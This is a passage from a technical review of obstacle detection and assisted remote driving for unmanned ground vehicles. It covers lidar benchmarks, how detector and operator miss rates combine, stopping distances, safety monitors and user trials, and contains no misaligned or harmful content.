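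Poles and small objects such as chairs were another cause. The software often misjudged the safety margin around things very close to the robot, and sometimes steered into them. More rarely, robots tried to drive under lorries and construction equipment. The safety drivers stopped them out of caution, although the robots might have fitted. Once, a robot drove over a steep rut and the impact shut it down, even though a person was following it.

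The people in these trials followed the robots in person, so the trials show what the detector missed but not whether a remote driver would have noticed it on camera. They are still more informative about pits and kerbs than tests with cones and barrels, such as a 2008 Army trial, because cones and barrels are among the easiest objects for a lidar to find.

### Benchmark results

A UGV designer would want to know what share of obstacles a detector finds at each distance and how many false alarms it raises per kilometre. Recent benchmarks provide some of this information.

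Cui and colleagues provide detection rates by distance. They placed lidars 1.5 m above the ground beside a straight campus road and recorded vehicles and bicycles passing. These are the shares of cars that one learned detector found:

| Lidar | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 beams | 89% | 17% | – | – |
| 32 beams | 87% | 79% | 67% | – |
| 80 beams | 88% | 90% | 93% | 90% |
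| 128 beams | 90% | 90% | 100% | 99% |

The 80-beam lidar did almost as well as the 128-beam one because the extra beams mostly pointed above the horizon. The 16-beam lidar became nearly useless for cars beyond 20 m, although it still found most of the larger SUVs.

The dashes mark distances without usable results. The other figures are probably higher than a UGV would achieve. The researchers removed frames in which the target had fewer than 40 lidar points, which excludes many of the hardest cases. They also trained and tested the detectors on the same stretch of road and did not measure false alarms. In addition, a car is far bigger than most things a UGV needs to avoid.

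Ming and colleagues tested small obstacles, using 1,270 lidar frames from city streets and a working mine. They scored each method with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of obstacle points correctly flagged, FP the number of road points wrongly flagged, and FN the number of obstacle points missed. Their method scored 0.94 on flatter mine terrain and 0.96 on bumpier terrain. For small obstacles in the middle of the road, where a vehicle would actually hit them, it scored 0.68 if they stood above the surface and 0.35 if they lay below it. If misses and false alarms were equally common, a score of 0.35 would mean that the software missed about two thirds of the points in potholes and cracks, and that about two thirds of the points it flagged were wrong.

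The score may understate performance in driving because it counts points rather than obstacles, and a vehicle can stop for a pothole after detecting only half of it. But every frame contained a small obstacle, so the test shows little about false alarms over long empty stretches. Ming and colleagues also give no detection rates by distance.

Tests with camera images measure false alarms per pixel. Researchers set the threshold so that the software flags 95 percent of the pixels that belong to unknown objects, then measure what share of the other pixels it flags by mistake. For unusual objects of many kinds, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports rates of 7.7 to 7.8 percent for the two versions of its method, and *LARAD* (2026) reports 2.5 percent. For obstacles on the road, *OoDDINO* reports 0.05 to 0.06 percent and *LARAD* reports 0.07 percent. The *LARAD* method has a known weakness with very small,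 isolated obstacles.

Even at 0.07 percent, an image with a million road pixels would have 700 wrong ones. These would be easy to filter out if they were scattered, but a single clump could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) also notes that these benchmarks are limited because they score only pixels in the road area and ignore vegetation, buildings and sky. A UGV in a field has no marked road area, so it could have many more false alarms than the scores suggest.

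### Can obstacle detection be fail-safe?

Roberts, Winstanley and Corke (1999), in *Issues in Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mining and Construction Vehicles*, argue that a system that only looks for obstacles can never be fail-safe. Such a system moves the vehicle forward whenever it detects no obstacle, whether the way is clear, the sensor has failed, or an obstacle has absorbed the signal or reflected it away from the sensor.

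Roberts and colleagues recommend terrain mapping instead. The vehicle may enter only places where its sensors have measured drivable ground, so if a sensor fails, it leaves a gap in the map that the vehicle may not enter. They also note that engineers usually use "fail-safe" to mean that a system has a safe response to the failures they anticipated, whereas users may think it means that the system can never fail. Terrain mapping might be fail-safe in the first sense but cannot be in the second.

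*Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a lidar that could not measure anything closer than about 50 cm. When an obstacle came nearer than that, the software treated the path as clear.

One partial remedy is to have the robot stop or signal for help if its detection software sends nothing for a set time, as in *Towards Safe Robotic Agricultural Applications* (2023), which tested a robotic mower in simulation. This helps when a program crashes or a cable breaks, but not when the detector is working normally and misses a rock.

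Bansal and colleagues showed mathematically that one lidar method always detects an obstacle whose height is at least ax + b, where x is the obstacle's distance and a and b depend on the sensor and the settings. If a were 0.01 and b were 0.1 m, the software would always detect a 30 cm obstacle within 20 m. With the same braking assumptions as before, a vehicle could then travel safely at up to about 33 km/h, provided that nothing shorter than 30 cm could harm it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a safety layer that uses this guarantee to stop the vehicle when the main software misses an obstacle.

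This partly answers the objection, because if the detector reports nothing, there is no obstacle above a known height within a known distance. But the proof holds only under stated conditions. The method starts by separating obstacles from flat, drivable ground, so it may not work on rough terrain. The proof also doesn't cover ditches, because it applies only to obstacles above a minimum height.

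Terrain mapping is less safe than the original argument suggests because software often fills gaps in the map. Hines and colleagues assume the gentlest possible slope in places the robot cannot see and let it plan a route across them, because a robot that refused to approach unseen ground could never discover that an apparent drop was a ramp. The robot is supposed to turn away if the slope proves too steep as it gets closer. Miller and colleagues fill small holes in the lidar data by interpolating between the points on either side, which could hide a narrow ditch. Their robots also mistook kerbs for gentle slopes, although the map had no gaps there.

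Roberts and colleagues are right that the way may be blocked even when an obstacle detector reports nothing, but it may also be blocked when a map shows clear ground. They accept direct detection as a warning system when a person or another system can correct its failures. Assisted teleoperation meets that condition only if the driver keeps watching for obstacles that the detector misses.

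## When an imperfect detector improves on the operator alone

Suppose the driver keeps watching as carefully as before, and the vehicle stops whenever either the driver or the detector finds an obstacle. The vehicle then hits an obstacle only if both miss it, so even a mediocre detector can catch most of the obstacles the driver misses, as long as the two tend to miss different ones.

### When either can stop the vehicle

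The share of obstacles that both miss is

combined miss rate = D × O

where D is the share of all obstacles that the detector misses, and O is the share of those missed obstacles that the operator misses too.

Suppose an operator misses 6 percent of obstacles, as the soldiers who worked alone on the simulated fence patrol did, and a detector misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, the operator also misses 6 percent of the obstacles that the detector misses. O is then 6 percent, and the combined miss rate is 0.20 × 0.06, or 1.2 percent. On a route with 1,000 obstacles, the operator alone would miss 60. The operator and detector together would miss 12, because the operator would catch 188 of the 200 that the detector missed.

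This detector is more than three times as likely as the operator to miss an obstacle, but it catches four fifths of the obstacles the operator misses. A detector that is worse than a person can therefore be worth having, provided the person keeps looking.

### When both miss the same obstacles

Some of the driver's errors are probably close to independent of the detector's. A driver who glances down at a map can miss any kind of obstacle, and a lidar will usually detect a large rock whether or not the driver is looking. But pits are hard to detect with either a camera or a lidar, for the same geometric reason, and dust can hide an obstacle from both.

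Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 obstacles are pits. The operator misses 42 of the pits and 18 of the other 900 obstacles, and the detector misses 80 pits and 120 others. Their overall miss rates are still 6 and 20 percent. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they miss about 36 of the same obstacles, about 34 of them pits. The combined miss rate is now 3.6 percent, three times the earlier 1.2 percent.

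In the worst case, all 60 of the operator's misses are among the detector's 200. O is then 30 percent, and the combined miss rate is 6 percent, the same as the operator's alone. As long as the operator's behaviour stays the same, adding the detector cannot raise the miss rate, because the combination misses only obstacles that the operator would have missed anyway.

If the operator starts to rely on the detector and looks away more often, the two together can do worse than the operator alone. They break even when O, the share of the detector's missed obstacles that the operator also misses, equals the operator's unaided miss rate divided by the detector's miss rate, which here is 6/20, or 30 percent. If the operator misses half of the obstacles that the detector misses, the combined miss rate is 10 percent, and the vehicle hits more obstacles than it would with no detector, when the miss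 rate is 6 percent.

The break-even point depends heavily on how good both parties are:

| Operator's miss rate when unaided | Detector misses 5% | Detector misses 20% | Detector misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 15% | 6% |
| 6% | cannot do worse | 30% | 12% |
| 25% | cannot do worse | 25/20: cannot do worse | 50% |

The operator and detector together cannot do worse than the unaided operator when the detector alone misses fewer obstacles than that operator, because misses would fall even if the operator stopped watching. The best operators have the most to lose from adding a detector. For example, a team that misses 3 percent of obstacles unaided gains nothing from a detector that misses half of them if the team then misses 6 percent of the obstacles the detector fails to flag.

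People's behaviour can change by much more than that. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a flight-simulation study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues. Participants without an automated aid missed only 3 percent of the events used to compare the groups. Participants with an aid did far worse when it gave no alert, and worse still when it gave them wrong information, even though their instruments showed what was happening.

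### When the operator has to confirm each alarm

The vehicle hits far more obstacles if it does nothing until the operator has confirmed the alarm, and the operator has come to act only on alarms. The detector finds 80 percent of the obstacles and the operator recognises 94 percent of those, so the vehicle stops for about 75 percent and hits the other 25 percent. The same operator and detector missed 1.2 percent when either could stop the vehicle.

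Most operators would also brake for an obstacle they saw themselves. The damage then comes from true alarms that they dismiss. Of the 60 obstacles the operator misses in the first example, the detector flags 48. If the operator checks the video, sees nothing and dismisses half of these alarms, the vehicle hits another 24 obstacles and the combined miss rate rises from 1.2 to 3.6 percent. Such mistakes are likely, because an operator who couldn't make out a pit before the alarm may still not see it afterwards.

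Asking for confirmation is meant to reduce needless stops caused by false alarms. If the operator and the detector can each stop the vehicle alone, it makes every needless stop that either one triggers. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which showed that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. This is compatible with the calculation above, which counts misses but not false alarms.

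### How reliable an aid has to be

Experiments with people include the changes in behaviour that the calculation leaves out. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 16 studies of people working with imperfect aids to find the reliability at which an aid stops helping. They scored each of 35 comparisons by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent.

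Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly for lack of a usable comparison with unaided people, and added three. They also measured the size of each effect instead of only its statistical significance. They put the crossover at 65 percent reliability, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

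The crossover also depends on just two of the 12 studies, the only ones in which an aid made people worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and Rein and colleagues say that without them there would be no crossover to estimate. In Skitka's flight simulation, one of the other ten studies, the aid caught 94 percent of events but had an overall effect of about zero, which Rein and colleagues had to estimate from incomplete data. Participants performed poorly when the aid failed, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the events it caught.

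None of the 12 studies involved a UGV. They covered tasks such as flying, air traffic control, baggage screening and visual search. Experienced car drivers did better with aids that were 71 and 96 percent reliable. Operating unmanned aircraft is closer to remote driving, and in an experiment on that task, people did slightly worse on average with an aid that was 80 percent reliable, although the difference was not statistically significant. Those operators had several tasks to do at once, so a busy remote driver might need an aid that is well above 70 percent reliable.

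A less reliable detector might also be enough to help a UGV's driver. Both analyses included only experiments in which people could see all the information that the aid used. A remote driver looking at flat video does not have the distances that a lidar measures, so the detector may find obstacles that the driver could not have found by looking harder.

Applying the figure to a UGV is difficult in any case, because "reliability" here means

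(hits + correct silences) / (hits + correct silences + misses + false alarms)

and a vehicle on an empty track produces as many correct silences as someone cares to count. Imagine a detector that flags 80 of 100 obstacles and raises 50 false alarms. With correct silences left out, its reliability is 80/150, or 53 percent. If the vehicle also passes 10,000 clear patches of ground without an alarm, the same detector is more than 99 percent reliable. Rein and colleagues ran into this with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions. It passed the 65 percent mark when they gave it credit for all its correct silences and failed when they gave it none.

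They found no reliable relationship between how much an aid helped and either its hit rate or the share of its alarms that were true, the figures a UGV designer would more naturally use. The 70 percent crossover is at best a warning that poor aids can do harm, and a designer shouldn't treat it as a specification for an obstacle detector.

### Whether the vehicle has room to stop

Finding an obstacle prevents a collision only if the vehicle can still stop, which is the third premise of the case for detection. The distance it needs is

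v × (latency + reaction time) + v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. At 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, the braking itself takes about 4.2 m. If the detector warns a remote operator and the whole loop takes 2 seconds, the vehicle travels another 10 m before the brakes engage, so it needs about 14 m. If software on the vehicle brakes after 0.2 seconds, the vehicle needs about 5 m.

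At this speed, cutting the loop from 2 seconds to 0.2 shortens the stopping distance by 9 m. Doubling the braking rate shortens it by only about 2 m, so better brakes would not make up the difference.

A remote operator may take longer than 2 seconds to respond. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, cite reaction times of 2 seconds for the great majority of drivers and 2.5 seconds in American road-design guidance, both for people inside their vehicles. Adding the 0.4 seconds of network delay measured on one real wireless link to the 2.5-second figure gives 2.9 seconds, which increases the stopping distance to almost 19 m.

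The difference matters because detectors often find small hazards late. In the earlier lidar example, the software could flag a 30 cm rock from about 21 m and a ditch 1 m wide from about 10 m. With a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, these are the highest speeds at which the vehicle could stop in time:

| Obstacle | Operator brakes after 2 s | Vehicle brakes after 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
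| Ditch, flagged at 10 m | 14 km/h | 26 km/h |
| Rock, flagged at 21 m | 24 km/h | 38 km/h |

At 18 km/h, if the detector only warns the operator about the ditch, the vehicle reaches the ditch just as the brakes engage and goes in at full speed. That detection counts as a miss in the combined miss rate. If the same detector is connected to the brakes, the vehicle stops almost 5 m short of the ditch.

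### Warning, stopping or steering

A false warning does less harm than any other false response, since the operator can ignore it and drive on. Warnings suit large obstacles that the detector finds from far away. At 18 km/h, a warning about the rock at 21 m leaves the operator about 7 m to spare. A designer could therefore have the detector warn the operator early and let the vehicle brake by itself only when the remaining distance gets close to the 5 m it needs.

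An automatic stop becomes more valuable as the signal delay grows. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon worked on "safeguarded teleoperation" for lunar rovers, in which a driver on Earth steers and the rover's software can stop it or override a command that would take it into danger. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. If the driver takes another 1.6 seconds to react, a rover moving at 1 metre per second would travel more than 4 metres before it began to brake.

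Above a certain speed, steering around an obstacle can take less room than stopping. A vehicle that can accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared needs one second to move 1.5 m sideways. At 18 km/h it travels 5 m in that time, slightly more than it needs to brake. At 55 km/h it travels about 15 m, while braking takes 39 m. However, steering around an obstacle requires clear ground beside it, and an abrupt swerve can roll a tall vehicle over.

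The best test of steering correction on a UGV comes from Anderson's (2013) doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles*. Twenty people remotely drove a utility vehicle through an outdoor course of barrels, for 1,200 runs in all. Anderson's software identified safe corridors between the obstacles and predicted how hard the vehicle would have to manoeuvre to stay inside one. It left the steering to the driver when the predicted threat was low and took over more of it as the threat rose.

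With the full system, drivers had 78 percent fewer collisions than without assistance and drove 26 percent faster, so lower speed can't explain the drop in collisions. Drivers also responded about 9 percent faster to a second task. On average, the software had just under 43 percent of the control over steering, yet drivers reported feeling more in control than when they steered unaided.

In another condition, Anderson showed drivers the safe corridor and the software's preferred steering on a visual overlay but left all the steering to them. These drivers collided more often than those whose steering the software corrected. This comparison is especially useful because both conditions used the same sensors and planning software and differed only in whether the software could correct the steering.

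About one assisted run in ten still ended in a collision. Anderson gives three main causes. The lidar had a large blind spot close to the vehicle, so the software relied on stored positions for nearby barrels, and its position estimate could be off by about half a metre. Its model of the vehicle's motion was also approximate. And because it controlled the steering but not the speed, a driver could approach a gap too fast for the wheels to turn in time. Letting the software brake as well might have prevented some of those collisions. The barrels were easy for a lidar to detect, so the 78 percent figure probably would not hold on ground with ditches.

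*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) also reports a gain, for a smaller robot. With shared control, the robot finished its task 30 percent faster and had "120% fewer collisions". Collisions cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the researchers may mean that unaided drivers had 120 percent more, which would be a reduction of about 55 percent.

Whether the software can act at all may matter more to the driver than how the two share the steering. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared blended steering with a system in which a simulated robot drove itself until the user pressed a button to take over. Users' preferences and reported workload did not differ significantly between the two. The study had no fully manual condition, so it doesn't show whether either arrangement was safer than driving by hand.

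### Who has authority to stop the vehicle

The low combined miss rate depends on a rule that the operator and the detector can each stop the vehicle and neither can override the other's stop. Designers will be tempted to weaken this rule, because a vehicle that stops for tall grass is useless unless someone can tell it to go on. If the operator can cancel an automatic stop with one button, each stop becomes an alarm that the operator has to judge, and the vehicle will again hit some of the 48 obstacles that only the detector found. A cautious compromise would be to let the operator restart the vehicle only at a crawl, so that a wrong decision does less damage and leaves time to correct it.

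Carnegie Mellon's safety monitor, the independent system introduced earlier, gives one answer to how an automatic stop should work. Wagner, Koopman and colleagues (2009), in *Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants*, describe the version for an experimental vehicle designed to weigh 8.5 tonnes and reach 80 km/h. It stops the vehicle if any of the following is true:

- the operator commands an emergency stop
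- the operator's control unit stops sending valid messages
- the vehicle's main controller stops sending valid commands
- the vehicle exceeds the speed limit that the operator has set
- two separate measurements of the vehicle's speed disagree

The vehicle's ordinary software can't override or disable the stop. The brakes are mechanical and engage when a signal disappears, so a broken wire also stops the vehicle. It can't move again until all the conditions are back to normal and the operator has issued a reset.

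One speed measurement comes from the motor controllers and the other from magnetic sensors in the wheel hubs. Their errors are nearly independent because the two have largely separate power supplies, different wiring and different mounting positions. Designers cannot separate an operator and an obstacle detector this thoroughly, since both have to detect the same ditch, but they could choose a detector whose weaknesses differ from the camera's.

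None of the five conditions concerns obstacles, so a vehicle within its speed limit could drive into a wall without triggering the monitor. The monitor helps avoid obstacles only indirectly, by enforcing the speed limit. At 80 km/h, with the braking rate used above, even an automatic stop takes about 87 m, which is farther than most detectors can find small hazards. If the operator sets a speed limit that lets the vehicle stop within the detector's range, the monitor prevents a software fault from making the vehicle exceed that limit.

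If the monitor is small and separate, engineers can also test it thoroughly and still keep changing the driving software. Underhill, Delecki and Sullivan (2025) have the same aim in *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated/Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, for off-road vehicles that work among people and use a lot of open-source code.

### What a needless stop can cost

A vehicle that stops for no visible reason can cause an accident behind it. Brettin and colleagues simulated this with about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of an urban street. In each simulation, a vehicle lost its radio link and suddenly braked to a standstill in front of a car or van. If the driver behind reacted within 1 second, 8 to 9 percent of the scenes ended in a collision. With a reaction time of 2 seconds, 49 to 73 percent did, depending on how the researchers modelled the driver's braking.

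These figures are not crash rates, because the simulation included only vehicles with another close behind, and many of the scenes were successive moments from the same pair of vehicles. But a detector that brakes for a clump of grass would create the same danger on a road or in a convoy, because the driver behind gets no more warning of a false alarm than of a lost link.

Braking half as hard reduced the collisions to about 1 percent for a driver who reacted in 1 second, and to between 19 and 35 percent for one who took 2 seconds. But it also lengthens the stopping distance. In the earlier example, the automatic stop would go from about 5 m to 9 m, which would leave almost no margin before the ditch.

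Away from traffic, a needless stop mostly wastes time, but it may leave a vehicle stuck on a muddy slope or standing where an enemy can see it. The detector's value therefore depends partly on how often it stops the vehicle by mistake. In the example with independent errors, it prevents 48 collisions per 1,000 obstacles. If it also causes 100 needless stops on the same route, it reduces total harm if the average needless stop does less than 48 percent as much harm as a collision. With 1,000 needless stops, the limit falls to about 5 percent. If the operator and detector both tend to miss pits, as in the second example, these limits are half as high.

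Stopping is also the usual response when the link fails and nobody can drive. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that braking in a straight line is not good enough for road vehicles. A minimal-risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a stable stop with as little danger to everyone as possible, so the vehicle has to take account of its surroundings. They cite a British standard, BSI Flex 1886, which requires the vehicle to have enough self-driving ability on board to carry out this manoeuvre when the link fails. German rules for remotely driven vehicles also require the manoeuvre but don't specify how the function must work.

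An automated vehicle often calls a remote driver because its software cannot handle its surroundings, such as a construction site. If the link then fails, the same software has to stop the vehicle safely there. The 2026 proposal would allow remote driving only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can reach a safe stop without the link. This would rule out many of the places where people most want to use UGVs, and the researchers accept that disasters and war zones might justify driving without such a system.

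## Trials of manual, assisted and autonomous driving

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether automated detection helps remote drivers avoid obstacles. In such a test, drivers would meet unexpected obstacles in the vehicle's path, half of the drivers would have a detector that catches a known share of those obstacles, and researchers would compare how many each group hits. In most experiments that control an aid's reliability, people look for targets or watch instruments, so the evidence about obstacles is indirect.

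In the trials where collisions occurred, assisted drivers usually had fewer than drivers working alone. But the obstacles were mostly solid, upright objects that a lidar detects easily, and the drivers expected them. Other trials found only that people used the controls less or finished sooner.

### Obstacles that only the driver could find

A few experiments come closer to a direct test because they include obstacles that the robot could not detect. In *HARMONI* (2025), 20 people remotely controlled a mobile robot among obstacles that were on its map, obstacles that became visible only within sensor range, and obstacles that were neither mapped nor detectable. Force feedback through the controller helped people keep to the path and avoid obstacles, particularly in cluttered places. The researchers also distracted the drivers with a window that appeared on the screen for 1.5 seconds. They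 kept it that short because longer distractions in pilot tests made people significantly worse at driving and more likely to hit obstacles they had not yet noticed.

In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*, ten participants each drove a four-legged robot in five trials, one of which included ropes that the robot's lidar could not detect. None of them let the robot touch the ropes. With only ten attempts, though, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The participants also stood beside the course and watched the robot directly, which gave them a much better view of the ropes than a camera would.

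In both studies, the sensors could either detect a given kind of obstacle or not. A real detector might miss 20 percent of rocks, which is probably harder for the driver to handle. Drivers can watch for ropes if they know the robot never detects them, but they have little reason to watch for rocks when the detector has just caught nine in a row.

### The Army's desert trial

The trial that most resembles real work with a UGV took place in 2008 at Fort Bliss, Texas. *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment* (Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, 2009) describes how 13 soldiers controlled an experimental four-wheeled vehicle from a workstation inside a second moving vehicle. The experimental vehicle followed a course of about 3.3 km along desert roads among dunes, at no more than 16 km/h.

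The researchers put barrels and traffic cones on the route. The vehicle's laser sensor could detect the barrels, and its software was supposed to steer around them. The cones were too short for the sensor, and in places the planned route led straight into them, so the soldier had to step in. Each soldier drove the course twice in each of three modes:

- teleoperation, with a joystick for steering and pedals for speed
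- autonomous driving, with a switch to teleoperation when the soldier needed to intervene
- autonomous driving with a "steerable waypoint", a target 20 to 60 m ahead of the vehicle that the soldier could swing to either side while the software kept choosing the path

| Average result | Teleoperation | Autonomy with teleoperation | Autonomy with steerable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
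| Time to pass an obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Time at a standstill per obstacle | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Distance from the ideal line at obstacles | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| Share of time the vehicle drove itself | 0% | 47% | 45% |
| Accuracy of answers about what would happen next | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Alban and colleagues publish no collision counts for any mode, so the trial cannot show which was safest. Distance from the ideal line is a poor substitute because an expert set that line by teleoperating the vehicle, which favours the soldiers who also teleoperated it. Even so, an extra metre of error near a cone could affect safety.

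Autonomy clearly slowed the vehicle, which averaged about 12 km/h under teleoperation and about 8 km/h in the other two modes. Some of the delay came from changing modes, because the vehicle had to stop before a soldier could take over. During a detour to read a sign, it stood still for an average of 27 seconds in the mode that switched between autonomy and teleoperation, compared with 3 seconds under teleoperation alone. But slower progress past the ten planned obstacles and on the detour seems to explain only about 110 of the 421 seconds lost in the switching mode. The vehicle probably lost most of the rest on open stretches where it was driving itself.

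The soldiers did not gain much spare capacity in return. They rated their workload on the six scales of the Task Load Index, and only frustration and their own performance differed significantly between modes. They rated both worse with the steerable waypoint than in either of the other modes. Letting the vehicle drive itself for almost half the time did not significantly lower their ratings of mental demand or effort.

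The autonomous modes did not make soldiers more aware of the vehicle's situation either. About once a minute, soldiers heard a question through their headphones, such as which way the vehicle was heading or how long it would take to reach the next area. Their answers to questions about the present did not differ significantly between modes. On questions about what would happen next, they answered more slowly with the steerable waypoint than in the other two modes. They were also less accurate in both autonomous modes than in teleoperation, though not significantly so (p = 0.09). Alban and colleagues suggest that soldiers who were not steering had to search the display for information that a driver would already have.

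In interviews, the soldiers gave teleoperation 9 out of 10, the autonomous system 7 and the steerable waypoint 4. They described "fighting the bot" when the software took a different path from the one they wanted. All 13 said they would still use the autonomous system in the field, partly because it would free them to look for roadside bombs. They worried that it would leave a concealed route to avoid something they would have driven over, and that it did not treat water as an obstacle.

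The trial may have put autonomy at a disadvantage. The soldiers had half a day's training and were tank drivers, whom the Army had taught to keep direct control of their vehicle at all times. The software is also 18 years old. But the trial also helped autonomy, because the experimenters gave the soldiers cues during the mission about which mode to use. An operator at work would have no one to warn them that the vehicle was about to fail to detect an obstacle.

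### Fewer collisions

In *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System*, Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues counted collisions. Their robot carries a camera and a screen on a wheeled base so that people can attend meetings from elsewhere. Twenty-four adults who had never used it drove it from their homes or offices through a web page. Each drove it around a room full of tables, chairs and whiteboards, once with assistance and once without, and half had the assistance first.

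The assistance software simulated each command before sending it to the motors. If the command would cause a collision, the software looked for a similar command that wouldn't, up to 20 degrees to either side. If it found none, the robot stayed where it was.

With assistance, collisions fell 69 percent, from an average of 3.46 per run to 1.08. The time needed rose from 135 to 199 seconds, partly because the robot sometimes would not move. If a driver could not free it within 30 seconds, an experimenter moved it by hand, but a UGV in a minefield would have nobody nearby to do this. The published times imply that experimenters moved the robot about 21 times in the 24 assisted runs.

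Even excluding time spent stuck, assisted runs took 38 seconds longer, so lower speed probably accounts for some of the 69 percent reduction. Some of the remaining collisions may have occurred because the robot's laser sensor scanned only a single horizontal plane and could miss tables, chairs and people's feet.

The researchers then repeated the analysis, accounting for participants' spatial ability, gaming experience, and how far they believe they control events. Assistance no longer had a significant effect on collisions or time. From this, they conclude that differences between people can outweigh the effect of assistance. But everyone drove in both modes, so a person's spatial ability was the same in each and cannot by itself explain why that person had fewer collisions with assistance.

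The second analysis also has 41 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent comparisons left for estimating random variation. Comparing each person's two runs would leave at most 23, because there were 24 people. The analysis may therefore have treated some runs as if they came from different people, which would make a real effect harder to detect. The simpler comparison, which used the difference between each person's two runs, seems more reliable.

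Assistance can also reduce collisions without intervening in the driving. In *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026), drivers averaged 0.75 collisions per run at baseline, 0.20 with one form of sensory aid and 0.30 with a system that included touch feedback. They also finished faster with the aids, in 46 and 43 seconds respectively, compared with 56 at baseline. Most of the baseline collisions were side-swipes against obstacles in the camera's blind spots, so the aids gave drivers information that the camera did not show. One participant had as many as six collisions, so a few people may account for much of the difference.

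Drivers with touch feedback were the fastest but had slightly more collisions than those with the other aid. The researchers attribute this to a change in how people drove. It looks like the trade-off in the Toronto search-vehicle study, where pairs finished sooner than single operators but did not clearly have fewer collisions.

These reductions of 60 to 73 percent are close to the 78 percent reduction in Anderson's outdoor trial of steering correction. The agreement is encouraging because the vehicles and forms of assistance were so different. But all three trials used obstacles that sensors could mostly detect, not pits.

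*CoNav Chair* (2025) describes a similar pattern for a powered wheelchair. A rider steering by hand took a wide turn around obstacles and still hit one, while shared control with the software produced a path without collisions. The rider sat in the chair and could look around, so this is only an analogy for remote driving.

### Less effort

Assistance can greatly reduce an operator's effort without making the vehicle any safer. In the legged-robot study, effort was measured as the average squared size of the joystick commands, which fell 51 percent with assistance, from 0.249 to 0.122. Participants moved the joystick during 88 percent of an average run without assistance and 42 percent with it. Some of this reduction was due to the design, because the software supplied part of each command.

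Assistance made little difference to safety. The robot's closest approach to an obstacle averaged 0.44 m with assistance and 0.45 m without it. The robot spent 1.8 seconds inside its half-metre safety margin with assistance, compared with 1.5 seconds without it. Neither difference was significant, and completion time did not differ significantly either.

One explanation is that people with a direct view of ten plain cylinders already drove well enough that the software had nothing to prevent. The researchers therefore also tested simulated operators. When the commands were almost ideal by the simulated operator's own criteria, the robot entered the safety margin in all ten manual runs and in none of the ten assisted runs. When the commands were highly erratic, five of the ten manual runs and all ten assisted runs reached the target within 130 seconds.

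Assistance may therefore help more when the person drives badly. But the simulated operator planned only a fraction of a second ahead, which probably made manual driving look worse than it would be with a person. The simulation also did not model boredom or growing trust in the software.

Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies, in *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, separate the time people spend giving commands from the time they spend paying attention. An experienced user at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory drove a small tracked robot four times over an easy road course of about 270 m and four times over a harder one of about 160 m that had kerbs, two flights of stairs and passing cars. He steered by hand in half of the runs, and in the other half he mostly chose a point in the camera image and let the robot drive there.

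| Course | Time giving commands, by hand | Time giving commands, with autonomy | Time to finish, by hand | Time to finish, with autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92–99% | 26–30% | 264–380 s | 355–370 s |
| Hard | 79–81% | 45–51% | 423–459 s | 448–488 s |

The user gave far fewer commands but never looked away from the screen. The robot's software could not detect drops or allow for the movement of cars. On the hard course, he cancelled a command because the robot would not have avoided a sunken planter. He also had to take over to lower the robot gently off a kerb. The percentages come from one user and eight runs, so they mean little for other operators. Still, the trial shows why less time at the joystick is weak evidence of spare attention. This user had walked both courses beforehand and knew where the planter was. An operator on an unfamiliar route would have had to watch the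 camera feed between commands to notice it.

Measures of stress add little evidence. In *HARMONI*, 13 of the 20 participants had a lower heart rate with the force cues, but the average reduction was about 1 percent, or less than one beat per minute at a heart rate of 80.

Highlighting hazards on the screen also makes remote driving feel easier. Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, tested this for automated shuttles in Germany. They seated 37 people at a remote-driving station and showed each 15 short videos of real streets. Some videos had no aid, some had boxes drawn around possible hazards, and some had both boxes and a warning sign. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), participants rated the task 2.7 without an aid and 2.2 with either aid. The aids did not change how critical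 they rated the hazards.

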